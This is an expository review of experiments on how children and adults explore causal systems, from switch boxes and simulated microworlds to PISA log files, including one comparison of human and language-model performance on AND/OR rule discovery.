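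The habit of testing switches one at a time seems real but not very strong. With six switches, it costs little money. Each test cost about 16 cents and halving saves two thirds of a test on average, so the single testers gave up about 11 cents a board, and only one of the five boards counted for payment. They had also pinned down the working switch on only 78% of boards, compared with 95% for people who tested several at once. But on the boards with 20 switches, where testing singly is tedious, only 4 of 18 people stuck to it.

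### Children who change everything at once

Educational psychologists have usually found that children are bad at controlling variables. A child who wants to know what keeps a plant healthy may change the water, the light and the fertilizer at once. According to an older view that goes back to Piaget, children do this because they are immature, and teachers have to correct it.

Bramley, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making*, propose another explanation. Someone who believes that most things they could try on a sick plant will do nothing should try several at once until something works. Adults know that water, light and fertilizer all matter to plants, so for them the problem is dense, meaning that many of the variables have an effect. A child may not know this, and would then be using a strategy that makes sense when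 few variables matter but doesn't suit this problem.

They tested 104 museum visitors aged 7 to 13 on a box with six switches and a row of lights, again in a sparse and a dense version. The first test that each child made shows what they were inclined to do:

| Age | Version | Turned on several switches first |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | sparse | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 7 to 9 | dense | 6 of 29 (21%) |
| 10 to 13 | sparse | 17 of 28 (61%) |
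| 10 to 13 | dense | 9 of 23 (39%) |

Both age groups tested several switches at once more often in the sparse version, where doing so helps. The evidence for this shift is modest for the first test, where the data are 2.3 times as probable if the version matters as if it does not. The evidence is much stronger for whole sequences of tests, where the same ratio is 56 for consistently testing several switches at once.

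Children benefit little from a good test if they cannot interpret the result. In the sparse version, all 15 of the older children who consistently tested several switches at once found the right one, but only 2 of the 6 younger children who did so succeeded. Testing one switch at a time may suit younger children because they can think about only one possibility at a time, not because they are guarding against confounds. Bramley and colleagues point out that children under seven also ask about single items in guessing games ("is it this parrot?") when asking about a group ("is it a bird?") would rule out more.

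These results count against the claim that young children cannot run a controlled test without instruction, since most of the youngest did so on their first try. They are weaker evidence that children's failures elsewhere are sensible choices. In the dense version, 9 of the 23 older children began with several switches, although the experimenters had just told them that five of the six worked. Only 10 of 20 older children in that version found the broken switch, compared with 16 of 25 younger ones. Bramley and colleagues suspect that the older children had their own ideas about electrical circuits.

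The switch box also makes it unusually easy to control variables. The experimenter turned every switch off before each test, so a child who did the least possible work and flipped just one switch automatically ran a controlled test. With a plant, the child has to keep the water and light the same on purpose. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same children both kinds of task and vary what they believe about plants.

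### Testing to confirm and testing to discriminate

In the switch-box experiments, some adults kept paying for tests after they had enough information to name the working switch. About a third did so with the wooden box and 21% online. In the sparse online version, seven people had found the working switch by elimination, without ever seeing the light come on, and six of them tested again. Of the 48 who had seen the light come on, only six tested again. In the experiment with five boards, people also made needless tests more often when they had not yet seen the light come on (10 of 23 boards) than when they had (11 of 139).

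This difference apparently arose because people wanted to see the effect occur. Psychologists use the term positive testing for choosing tests that should produce the effect one's favored hypothesis predicts. Forgetfulness does not explain the difference, because forgetful people would repeat tests whether or not they had seen the light. General caution does not explain it well either. In the dense version, people who had found the broken switch by elimination showed no particular tendency to turn it on and confirm that nothing happened (2 of 7 tested again, compared with 13 of 31 of the rest), though these numbers are small.

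Positive testing wasted a few cents here, but it does more harm when rival hypotheses predict the same effect. *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis, 2014) studied such cases with a simulated computer chip that had three components. People saw two wiring diagrams, one of which was correct. Turning on a component would turn on the components it was wired to, but each wire worked only 80% of the time. People could test as often as they liked before choosing a diagram, but each test took 10 cents off a possible one-dollar bonus.

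Suppose in one diagram A turns on B, and B turns on C. In the other, A turns on both B and C directly. A positive tester will turn on A, because that could light up the whole chip in either diagram. But this also means the test does little to show which diagram is right, and its expected information gain is only 0.12 bits. Turning on B has an expected gain of 0.61 bits. If C comes on, the first diagram must be correct, and if C stays off, the odds are five to one in favor of the second.

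To measure positive testing, the researchers scored each component by the share of a diagram's wires that it could set off, using whichever diagram gave the larger share. In the example, A scores 1, B scores one half and C scores 0. They compared these scores and the information gains with the choices 105 people made on 27 pairs of diagrams. Neither measure predicted the choices well by itself, but a weighted blend of the two did. Many people fell somewhere between confirmers and discriminators, and those who gave more weight to information gain chose the right diagram more often (correlation 0.44).

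In that experiment, relying on positive tests would have lowered accuracy only a little. A perfect reasoner who always chose the positive test would have picked the right diagram 85% of the time after one test, compared with 92% for one who always chose the most informative test. The researchers therefore asked what people would do if positive testing lowered accuracy more. They gave 122 new people 20 puzzles with four components. For half of these people, positive testing was a poor strategy, giving 62% accuracy after one test against 91% for the most informative test. For the other half, it was nearly as good (93% against 95%). Both groups then got the same 20 three-component puzzles, and the people for whom positive testing had worked poorly chose more discriminating tests than the others did.

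*Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis, 2015) reports an experiment in which people relied more on positive testing when they were under time pressure. This makes sense if positive testing takes less thought. A positive tester only has to imagine what a test would do if one hypothesis were true, while a discriminating tester has to imagine it for both hypotheses and compare the results. People seem able to use the discriminating strategy, and do so when they have the time and a reason to.

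The ability to choose informative tests develops slowly. In *Causal intervention strategies change across adolescence*, Nussenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2019) gave 40 chip puzzles to 90 people aged 7 to 25, allowing one test per puzzle. The weight people gave to information gain rose through childhood and most of adolescence, then leveled off. It also rose from the first half of the session to the second, by about the same amount at every age, even though participants got no feedback until the end.

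It is less clear why older people choose better tests. School science might be part of the reason, but Nussenbaum and colleagues doubt that it is the whole reason, because the change was gradual and a single lesson on experiments would produce a jump. One clue they found is that people whose confidence in their answers tracked the strength of the evidence chose more discriminating tests, whatever their age. *Causal Information-Seeking Strategies Change Across Childhood and Adolescence* (Nussenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the work, suggests that people improve by noticing how well their earlier tests told the hypotheses apart. Younger children may also prefer several easy tests to one well-planned test, but the experiment allowed only one test per puzzle.

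### Puzzles without a list of answers

Choosing between two diagrams is much easier than working one out from nothing. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which people had to draw the hidden links in systems of three or four parts. Four parts can form 543 different networks without loops. In each test, people could turn any part on, hold it off or leave it free to respond, and then they drew their best guess.

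They got between half and two thirds of the links right, where guessing would get a third. Most of them seemed to keep a single diagram in mind and change a link or two when new evidence did not fit, rather than weigh many diagrams at once. (The title refers to a comparison by the philosopher Otto Neurath, who likened thinkers to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, plank by plank.)

In the switch-box paper, Coenen and colleagues also interpret these experiments as evidence that people hold most of a system still to save mental effort, and use this to explain why people like to test parts one at a time. The data are mixed. In one experiment with 111 students, 38% of tests turned one part on, held another off and left the third free, which isolates a single possible link. But another 39% turned one part on and left both others free, and in an earlier experiment with 120 people, only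 12% of tests on the three-part systems were of the isolating kind.

People also often failed to hold a part fixed when they needed to. Suppose A turns on B and B turns on C. Anyone who turns on A will see both B and C come on, and may conclude that A also affects C directly. To check, they have to turn on A while holding B off. Many people never ran that test, and the most common mistake on this system was to draw an extra link from A to C, which 17 of the 111 students did.

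The students' explanations fit the idea that they were saving effort better than their settings do. Bramley and colleagues asked them to write down the reason for each test on the last system. At first most wanted to see what one part could affect, and later most were checking a single link. Their questions were narrow whether or not they held the other parts fixed. The weakness of this approach is that someone who asks only about A and C, before finding the route through B, has no reason to hold B off.

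In all these puzzles, the system goes back to rest before the next test. *Active causal structure learning in continuous time* (Gong, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2023) let people act again before the system had come to rest. The devices had three or four parts, and when a part came on, it turned on the parts it was linked to 90% of the time, after about a second and a half. People had 45 seconds and six clicks to discover the links. If they clicked again too soon, the effects of the two clicks got mixed up. In one of the paper's examples, six events have twelve possible histories under a single diagram, and with a few more events there can be millions.

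The 74 people in the first experiment identified 67% of the links correctly in devices without loops and 51% in devices with loops, where one click can set off a long series of events. Guessing would give 25%. Irregular delays seemed to lower accuracy slightly (55%, against 62% with regular delays), but the difference could be due to chance. Some people mistook the order of events for a causal chain. When A turned on both B and C directly, 18% decided that whichever came on first had turned on the other.

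Gong and colleagues conclude that people chose when and where to click so that events stayed simple enough to follow but still taught them something. An explorer can do this by waiting for the device to go quiet between tests, which is much like running a trial with no change. In a second experiment, people could also block a part, which stopped it from coming on or affecting other parts. Accuracy on devices with loops was 52%, almost the same as without blocking, so blocking did not obviously help.

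### People and language models on AND rules

In earlier experiments, adults who watched someone else demonstrate a machine that needs two causes at once often missed this AND rule, while preschool children did better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether adults would still have trouble if they could choose the tests themselves.

In an online experiment, 306 adults played a game about a machine and four objects, two of which were "nexioms". Either nexiom alone switched on the machine for half of the players (an OR rule), while the other half needed both (an AND rule). A third of the players were explorers, who could put any objects on the machine and stop when they liked. After saying which objects were nexioms, the explorers were told about the two possible rules for the first time and asked which one applied.

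Testing each of the four objects alone is enough to find both nexioms under an OR rule. Under an AND rule those tests all fail, but four more, each leaving out one object, will find the nexioms. The explorers averaged 6.4 tests for OR rules and 9.6 for AND rules. Under AND rules they typically tested single objects first, then pairs.

The other two thirds of the players did not control the evidence. Each watcher saw all the tests and results of one explorer. Each proposer suggested tests, as an explorer would, but received the results of tests that an explorer had made. For AND rules, the scores were as follows:

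| Group | Named exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Watchers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

Explorers and watchers had the same evidence, so the explorers' advantage must come from how they used it. An explorer presumably runs each test to answer a particular question and knows how the result bears on that question, while a watcher has to guess why someone would try objects 1 and 3 together.

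The proposers' score is harder to interpret. Samiei and colleagues conclude from it that planning tests does not help unless people also see the results of those tests. But the proposers were worse off than people who had planned nothing. Proposers who mistook the results they saw for those of their own tests would have been learning from false data, and those who did not would have had to keep two series of tests apart. Either problem could explain a score close to guessing, so the score may reflect the mismatched feedback more than the value of planning.

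Choosing the tests did not make AND rules as easy as OR rules. Among the explorers, 34 of 51 got both the rule and the objects right for AND, compared with 48 of 51 for OR. Samiei and colleagues also gave the task to six language models, which could take the same actions as the explorers:

| | AND: rule and objects right | OR: rule and objects right |
|---|---|---|
| Human explorers | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
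| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally scored below the "top humans" on AND rules. This comparison means little because the top humans were six people per rule whom the researchers chose for getting everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the explorers as a whole on both rules. Its lead on AND rules is less certain than the percentages suggest, because the 24 trials were six puzzles, each run four times at a setting that keeps a model's answers nearly the same each time. Newer models have replaced all six models tested, so the table is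 a poor guide to what current ones can do.

The models also did worse on AND puzzles than on OR puzzles, and for some the gap was much wider than for people. DeepSeek Reasoner solved every OR puzzle but only a third of the AND puzzles. When a model named the wrong objects, it was usually wrong about only one of the four. Such near misses were less common among people, and 16% of the explorers got both the objects and the rule wrong on AND puzzles.

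## Laboratory experiments with simulated dynamic systems

Most microworlds are harder to explore than a switch box, because each output starts from its value at the previous step and some outputs also change by themselves. Adults who are free to explore such a system often begin to vary one thing at a time (VOTAT) without being taught to. They still learn only part of the structure, and they tend to learn less when they have a target to reach or when familiar variable names make them think they already know how the system works.

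### A tank with four species

Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak published the best-known experiments of this kind in *The Impact of Goal Specificity on Strategy Use and the Acquisition of Problem Structure* (1996). They simulated a biology laboratory with a tank of sea animals. Students could change four inputs, such as the water temperature, and see how the numbers of four species changed. The number of one species also fell over time on its own.

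Decay makes an input's effect hard to judge, even when a student changes only that input. Suppose a species starts at 100 and loses a tenth of its population at each step, while one input adds 20 per step. A student who turns this input on and leaves it on will see 110, then 119, then 127.1. The increases are 10, 9 and 8.1, so the input looks weak and seems to be getting weaker, although it adds 20 every time.

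In the first experiment, 36 students explored the tank over four rounds, and the researchers classified each student's strategy in each round:

| Strategy | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Change-all | 24 of 36 (67%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |
| VOTAT | 7 of 36 (19%) | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| Other | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |

On a test of their knowledge of the structure, students who used VOTAT scored 2.25 on average, and those who changed everything at once scored 0.78. The students chose their own strategies, so part of the difference may be because abler students chose VOTAT. Surprisingly, even VOTAT users found only about two of the six weights in the system, although five trials would in principle be enough to find them all if the species do not affect each other. The students evidently found it easier to run a good test than to work out what its result meant.

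### A target to reach

In the second experiment, Vollmeyer and colleagues gave some of their 60 students a target for the tank at the start and told the others only to find out how the tank worked. They also taught some students in each group to vary one thing at a time (VOTAT). Later, everyone had to bring the tank to the target, and then to a new one.

Students who knew the target gradually moved away from VOTAT while they were still supposed to be exploring. They compared the current numbers with the target and changed whichever inputs seemed likely to close the gap. This usually means changing several inputs at once, because several species are off target at the same time. These students did well on the target they had practiced but worse on the new one.

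The researchers explained this with a theory that David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar had proposed in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), after watching people work out what an unexplained key did on a programmable toy vehicle. In this theory, discovery is a search through two spaces, one of possible rules and one of possible tests and their results. Someone who wants to understand the tank has to search both, using a rule to choose the next test and the result to reject rules. Someone who only wants to reach a target can search just the second space, moving from one setting to a better one until the numbers match.

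The psychologist John Sweller argued instead that targets get in the way of learning because constantly comparing the current state with the target takes up working memory, which leaves less for noticing rules. *Goal Specificity Effects on Hypothesis Testing in Problem Solving* (Burns and Vollmeyer, 2002) compared the two explanations by having people think aloud while they explored a simpler system with three inputs and three outputs. People with a target again did worse. Those without one spent more of their effort testing hypotheses, though this difference appeared only over time. Giving people a hypothesis to test also improved their performance. These results fit the two-space theory well, but they do not rule out Sweller's, since being given a hypothesis may also reduce mental effort.

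Specific goals can also help. Pretz and Zimmerman, in *When the goal gets in the way*, asked people to predict which way a balance scale would tip, given weights at various distances from the middle. Some of the people without a specific goal discovered the rule. Among those who never discovered it, however, the people with a specific goal were faster and more accurate on difficult problems. People who are unlikely to find the rule may therefore do better to concentrate on results. *Goal Specificity and Learning* reviews this research and also cites findings that specific goals can help people learn, and a theory that the effect depends on whether the goal suits what they have to learn. In the tank, for example, a student who managed to raise the population of one species while holding the other three steady would almost certainly have to find out which input affects which species.

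The practical advice is to explore before setting a target, but this is hard for people who have a job to finish, as most users of AI models do.

### Familiar names

Beckmann and Goode (2013), in *The benefit of being naïve and knowing it*, tested whether a system is easier to learn when its parts have familiar names. They used 80 psychology students and a system with three inputs and three outputs. In the familiar version, light, water and temperature affected a tree's cherries, leaves and beetles. In the neutral version, controls A, B and C affected displays X, Y and Z. Two other versions mixed the two sets of names. The equations were the same in all four versions.

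Before touching the system, students marked which links they expected. There were 12 possible links (nine from an input to an output and three from an output to itself), of which six existed. The students then ran 21 tests and updated their diagrams after each one. On the scale for knowledge, 0 is what a guesser would score and 1 is perfect:

| Names of inputs | Names of outputs | Tests that changed one input or none | Final knowledge |
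|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 9.6 of 21 | 0.04 |
| Familiar | Neutral | 9.4 of 21 | 0.17 |
| Neutral | Familiar | 9.1 of 21 | 0.23 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 12.4 of 21 | 0.33 |

After 21 tests, students working with the simulated cherry tree knew no more about it than someone filling in the diagram at random. Their initial expectations were right about as often as they were wrong, so the tree's behavior was not counterintuitive.

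One possible reason is that students who see cherries try to grow more of them, which gives them a target. In that case the names of the outputs should matter most, since students have no reason to want more of an output called X. Beckmann and Goode found no significant difference between familiar and neutral outputs and concluded that the data do not support this explanation. The difference was in the predicted direction and close to significant (p = 0.066), so targets may have played some part. But familiar input names lowered the average score by about 0.17, compared with about 0.12 for familiar output names, and a wish for more cherries does not explain why input names matter.

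Beckmann and Goode prefer the explanation that familiar names lead people to assume links without testing them. In the cherry tree version, 11 of 20 students marked at least six links in advance, compared with 3 of 21 in the neutral version. Across all four versions, students who marked six or more links explored less systematically, learned less and steered worse. This last result is only a correlation. A student who marks six links between unnamed controls and displays is guessing, and students who guess at the start may also be careless later.

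The assumptions in these studies were no better than chance. Names are more helpful when they suggest the right links. Beckmann and Goode discuss an experiment by Ard Lazonder and colleagues (2009), in which familiar names gave people a head start of 6 points on a 12-point scale of knowledge. These people then gained 3.56 points by exploring, while people given abstract names gained 9.05. Beckmann and Goode take this as evidence that familiar names hinder learning and call the original researchers' more favorable reading a mistake. The raw gains are misleading, though, because someone who starts with 6 points can gain only 6 more. If the abstract group started near zero, it gained about 75% of the points available to it, compared with 59% for the familiar group. That gap is much smaller, and the familiar group would have finished slightly ahead. People who want to understand a system should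 use the information in its labels, provided that they check it.

Beckmann, Birney and Goode (2017), in *Beyond Psychometrics*, tried to help people learn the structure of a system. They gave 240 students either a simulated cherry tree or a black box with neutral names, and 14 tests. Half had to start by assuming that no links existed and look for those that did, while the other half had to assume that every link existed and look for those that did not.

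| Names | Starting assumption | Did not test every input alone | Tested every input alone | Did so after a no-change trial | Final knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No links | 3 | 28 | 26 | 0.57 |
| Neutral | All links | 15 | 25 | 19 | 0.41 |
| Familiar | No links | 18 | 33 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Familiar | All links | 14 | 34 | 13 | 0.33 |

(The three middle columns are numbers of students, and each student appears in only one of them.)

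Students given the black box, with its neutral names, did better when they started by assuming no links, while those given the cherry tree, with its familiar names, did better when they assumed every link and tried to eliminate some. Assuming no links was apparently hard with the cherry tree, since students told to do so drew first diagrams that already leaned more towards links than those of students with the black box. The instruction to eliminate links hardly changed how students tested the cherry tree, so it probably helped by changing how they interpreted the results. It did not remove the disadvantage of the familiar names.

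### Changes that happen by themselves

In the same table, 190 of the 240 students tested every input by itself, but only 70 of them began with a no-change trial, watching what the system did with all inputs at zero. The familiar names made this less common. With the black box, 45 of 116 students began with a no-change trial, compared with 25 of 124 with the cherry tree. Students who thought they already knew how a tree grows may have seen no point in running one.

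Schoppek and Fischer found evidence that the habit of watching matters more in a system that keeps changing without user input. They built a microworld called Dynamis2, in which students give three medicines to control three substances in a patient's blood. The simulation advances every second whether or not the student does anything, and each run lasts 250 steps. In one system, a substance called Muron keeps a tenth of its value each second and gains twice the dose of medicine A. A steady dose of 45 holds it at 100, because 10 remains and the medicine adds 90. When the dose stops, Muron falls to 10 and then to 1. A student can see this decay by using PULSE, which means giving a dose, setting all doses back to zero and waiting.

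The researchers analyzed data from 162 of the 165 participants. Each participant worked on either MicroDYN or Dynamis2 in each of two sessions, two days apart, so the researchers could test whether practice on one system helped with the other. Students who had practiced on MicroDYN did better on Dynamis2 than students who were new to it, and the gain was about 40% of what practice on Dynamis2 itself would have brought. Practice on Dynamis2 brought no detectable benefit for MicroDYN. Schoppek and Fischer had predicted this asymmetry, reasoning that a fast and difficult system leaves people little working memory for learning a general strategy.

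They had also predicted that VOTAT would account for the benefit, but PULSE appeared to explain it better. Students who had practiced on MicroDYN used PULSE an average of 5.2 times while exploring Dynamis2, compared with 1.9 times for those who had not. Among students who moved from MicroDYN to Dynamis2, those who had used PULSE more in the first system also tended to steer better in the second (correlation 0.46, compared with 0.27 for VOTAT).

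The case for PULSE is plausible but not yet strong. The researchers looked at it only after VOTAT had failed to explain the result. VOTAT was unlikely to explain it because nearly everyone used it, which left little variation to relate to performance. On average, students in every group tested between 82% and 94% of the Dynamis2 inputs singly at least once. The benefit of practice was significant only in a one-sided test, and some of it may have come from having done a similar task two days earlier. The experiment does clearly show that PULSE use varies a lot between people who all use VOTAT. PULSE probably matters more in Dynamis2 because every system there changes by itself, whereas only half of the MicroDYN systems do.

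### Steering without knowing the structure

Some psychologists doubt that people need to learn the structure of a system at all. Their best-known evidence comes from a simulated sugar factory that Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent described in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984). The participant chooses the size of the workforce and tries to keep production at 9,000 tons. Apart from a small random error, the rule is

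production = 2 × workforce − previous production

with production in thousands of tons and the workforce in hundreds. If the factory made 6,000 tons last time, 900 workers will make 12,000 tons, then 6,000, then 12,000 again. With practice, people became better at hitting the target but no better at answering questions about how the factory worked. When Berry and Broadbent explained the task to people, the opposite happened, and their answers improved but their steering did not.

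People may have relied on input-output knowledge, since there were only twelve production levels and they had to remember just one workforce that worked well at each.

The main objection to such studies is that participants had a target from the first step, like the students given a target in Vollmeyer's tank experiment, who also learned to reach it without learning much else. Geddes and Stevenson (1997), in *Explicit Learning of a Dynamic System with a Non-Salient Pattern*, tested this objection with another of Berry and Broadbent's tasks. People who had to look for the pattern gained more knowledge that they could state than people who only had to reach the target. Participants' ignorance of the structure thus seems to result at least partly from what the experimenters asked them to do.

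*Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals* (Davis, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) presents a harder case for the objection. Its two experiments varied how much people stood to gain from learning the causal structure, but people still did not build causal models. They behaved more like a simple controller that reacts to the current state. Another report on the project, *Human dynamic control under changing goals* (2020), adds that telling people about changing goals improved neither their knowledge of the structure nor their steering. People still had something to control, so the results do not show what they would do with time set aside for exploring. But they suggest that a good reason to learn the structure is not enough to make people learn it.

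People can also steer without much knowledge after exploring freely. The students with the cherry tree scored close to zero on knowledge but still steered much better than a computer that chose settings at random. Beckmann and Goode attribute this to "ad hoc control", in which a person repeats whatever helps and does the opposite after making things worse. However, in an earlier experiment with 75 people, reported in *You need to know* (Goode and Beckmann, 2010), those who received no information about the structure steered no better than random. If ad hoc control were enough, they should have beaten random settings too. The students with the cherry tree had already run 21 tests, and they may have remembered some settings and responses that their diagrams did not capture.

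In that earlier experiment, people who received the complete structure steered best. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters decided who got the information. In *With a little help*, Goode and Beckmann then tested whether being shown the structure also helps people who have already explored the system. First, 98 students explored a system and tried to steer it. Half then watched a demonstration of what each input did, while a diagram of the links gradually appeared on the screen. When everyone steered again, the students who had seen the demonstration improved immediately, and those among them who scored higher on a reasoning test benefited more.

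In an earlier study by Heinz-Martin Süß (1996), people who studied a diagram of a simulated shirt factory learned more about its structure than people who explored it, but they steered it no better. Goode and Beckmann point out that this factory had 24 variables and 38 links, which may be too many to use even on paper. Goode later found that people made almost no use of the structure once they had to consider three links at the same time to reach one target.

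Schoppek and Fischer conclude that some people rely on structural knowledge and others do not. In Dynamis2, people who knew more of the structure generally steered better (correlation 0.41), but there were many exceptions. One participant scored more than a standard deviation below average on structural knowledge but 1.7 standard deviations above average on steering. Others knew the structure well but steered badly.

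## Log files from school assessments

The laboratory experiments had dozens or hundreds of participants, many of them university students. Computer-based school assessments reach thousands of children and log every setting they try. Researchers use these logs to find out how many children explore systematically and whether it helps them. They cannot learn this from the answers alone, because some students guess the right diagram and others run perfect tests but draw the wrong one.

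### How researchers code a log

A raw log is a list of settings and times, so researchers need rules for turning it into a strategy. Molnár and Csapó coded each press of the Apply button by what the student could have learned from it. This is how they coded the student who explored the effects of two cat foods on a cat:

| Step | Miaow | Catnip | What the step could teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | what the cat does with no food |
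| 2 | 0 | 0 | nothing new (repeat) |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | the effect of Miaow, tested in isolation |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | nothing new (repeat) |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | the effect of Catnip, with Miaow left on |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | nothing new (repeat) |

After step 5 the student had enough information to draw the correct diagram. Molnár and Csapó call such exploration theoretically effective, whether or not the student then draws the right arrows. They scored isolated variation separately, with 0 points for a student who tested no input in isolation, 1 for some inputs and 2 for all of them. This student gets 1 point, because Catnip was never on by itself.

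A student can also collect enough information by changing several inputs together in different proportions, rather than varying one thing at a time (VOTAT). About 15% of the theoretically effective explorations in the study did not use VOTAT.

The coding rules matter when comparing studies. Ruby, Weise and colleagues (2026), in *Double-checks or better no repeated steps?*, count only isolated variation as VOTAT, so they would class the student with the cat as an ineffective explorer. Many studies also code VOTAT as a yes or no for each student, so a student who uses it from the start is coded the same as one who first uses it after ten muddled trials. Nicolay, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *Unsuccessful and successful complex problem solvers*, used a finer code, classifying every action that 1,276 students took in six tasks and recording which combination of strategies each student used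 on each task. The four strategies (VOTAT, HOTAT, no-change and change-all) allow 15 possible combinations.

Molnár and Csapó also tried to infer from the order of the steps whether students used a strategy deliberately. In another task, students had to find out how a green and a blue powder affect the sweetness of a drink. One student tried green alone at step 1, added blue at step 2, and tried blue alone only at step 6. Because the two isolated tests were so far apart, the researchers coded the strategy as not deliberate. But the student may have gone back to test blue alone because step 2 had not isolated its effect. The code measures whether students ran their useful tests promptly, which is only a rough sign of intention.

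Scores based on the logs were more consistent across tasks than scores based on students' answers (reliability of 0.86 to 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.86). Students therefore seem to have fairly stable habits of exploration, though Molnár and Csapó say more work is needed to establish what the log scores measure.

### Exploration and age

Molnár and Csapó tested 4,371 Hungarian students aged 9 to 18, from 180 classes in 50 schools. They analyzed six tasks, none of which had outputs that changed by themselves, so testing each input in isolation was the best strategy for all of them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of behavior, separately for three age groups:

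| Pattern of isolated variation across the tasks | Grades 3–5 | Grades 6–7 | Grades 8–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 30.9% | 32.2% |
| Rare | 23.6% | 14.0% | 16.2% |
| Some on the easiest tasks, little on harder ones | 24.7% | 26.2% | – |
| Often on the easiest tasks, little on harder ones | – | 10.3% | 17.6% |
| None at first, then consistent | – | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| Consistent from the start | 11.1% | 14.2% | 26.3% |

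(A dash means that the analysis found no such group at that age.)

The share of consistent explorers more than doubled between the youngest and the oldest group. But the two weakest groups, which made up 64% of the youngest students, still made up 45% of those in Grades 6–7 and 48% of those in Grades 8–12. Growing older and going to school seem to help some students a great deal and others hardly at all. The study compared students of different ages rather than following the same students over time, so it cannot show how any individual developed.

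University students do much better. Wu and Molnár (2022), in *Analysing Complex Problem-Solving Strategies from a Cognitive Perspective*, classed 84% of 1,343 students as proficient explorers, and Csányi and Molnár (2025), in *Looking beyond students' exploration and learning strategies*, found 85% in another sample. Universities select their students, so this difference is weak evidence of what happens to everyone else after school.

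Some of the weak explorers may not have been trying. The Hungarian school test had no consequences for students, so those who wanted to finish quickly could click a few times and move on. Csányi and Molnár studied effort as well as strategy, and the students in their weakest group took the fewest steps. They may have lacked motivation, but students who didn't know what to do would also take few steps. The share of students who never test an input in isolation is therefore probably higher than the share who are unable to.

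### Climate Control

A larger study uses data from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. In 2012, PISA included a task called Climate Control, in which students have a new air conditioner and no instructions. They move three unlabeled sliders, watch the temperature and humidity, and draw a diagram of which slider affects what. They then have to bring the temperature and humidity to target levels.

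Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati (2015), in *Computer-generated log-file analyses as a window into students' minds?*, analyzed the logs of 16,219 students from 44 countries and economies. Students who used VOTAT did much better, and the same relation held between countries. According to Ruby and colleagues, using VOTAT correlated at 0.67 with success at finding the structure and at 0.61 with success at controlling the system. In the smaller studies they list, the correlations range from 0.47 to 0.76 for finding the structure and from 0.32 to 0.40 for controlling the system.

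These are strong correlations for educational research, but they do not show how much a student would gain by switching to VOTAT. Students who are good at planning tests are probably also good at interpreting diagrams and hitting targets. The comparison between countries is even weaker evidence of cause, since countries with better schools are likely to do well on both measures. *Automatic Scoring of Items in PISA 2012 Problem Solving* (2018) also explains that the strategy itself earned credit in some tasks, so the link between strategy and score is partly built in there.

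PISA has continued to test whether students control variables when they investigate a problem. *Evaluating Students' Scientific Inquiry Strategies in Large-Scale Digital Assessments*, by Srivastava, Linsenmayer and colleagues, describes tasks for the 2025 round that assess this.

### The right evidence and the wrong answer

Many students who collect all the evidence they need still draw the wrong diagram. In the Hungarian study, this happened more often on tasks with several outputs:

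| Inputs and outputs | Age group | Had enough evidence | Correct, with enough evidence | Correct, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | Grades 3–5 | 58% | 80% | 72% |
| 2 and 1 | Grades 8–12 | 76% | 71% | 75% |
| 2 and 2 | Grades 3–5 | 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 2 and 2 | Grades 8–12 | 73% | 41% | 2% |
| 3 and 3 | Grades 3–5 | 36% | 40% | 23% |
| 3 and 3 | Grades 8–12 | 58% | 61% | 26% |

On the easiest task, students without enough evidence did about as well as those with it. The task had only two possible arrows and both were correct, so a student who assumed that everything mattered got full marks. Such a task cannot show whether a student has learned anything by exploring. On the task with two inputs and two outputs, guessing almost never worked, but even among the oldest students with enough evidence, most answered incorrectly.

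Students who promptly tested each input in isolation were far more successful. On the harder tasks, 63–79% of them drew the right diagram in Grades 3–5, 71–89% in Grades 6–7, and 81–91% in Grades 8–12. Molnár and Csapó summarize this as "at least 80%", which is true only of the oldest group. About 85% of the explorers they coded as not deliberate failed on these tasks.

One likely reason is that isolated tests are easier to interpret, because the student has no earlier effect to subtract. The looser form of VOTAT worked fairly well on simple tasks but usually failed on complex ones, which fits this explanation. However, students chose their own strategies, so another possible reason is that those who ran isolated tests were already better at reasoning.

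Testing each variable separately does not always lead to a solution. A group of 1,399 Finnish ninth-graders had to work out how three kinds of training affect a handball team. Of the 666 who tested each kind separately, 523 (79%) solved the task. Only 21 of the other 733 (3%) solved it, so separate testing was close to necessary for this task.

The researchers who analyzed the Finnish logs compared the 523 students with the 143. The two groups took about the same number of actions and the same amount of time. But running several trials in a row without drawing anything was more common among the students who failed, and drawing several arrows in a row was more common among those who succeeded. The researchers suggest that students who put off drawing had to keep more results in their heads. Confusion could also have caused the delay, since a student who cannot make sense of a result has nothing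 to draw and may well run another trial.

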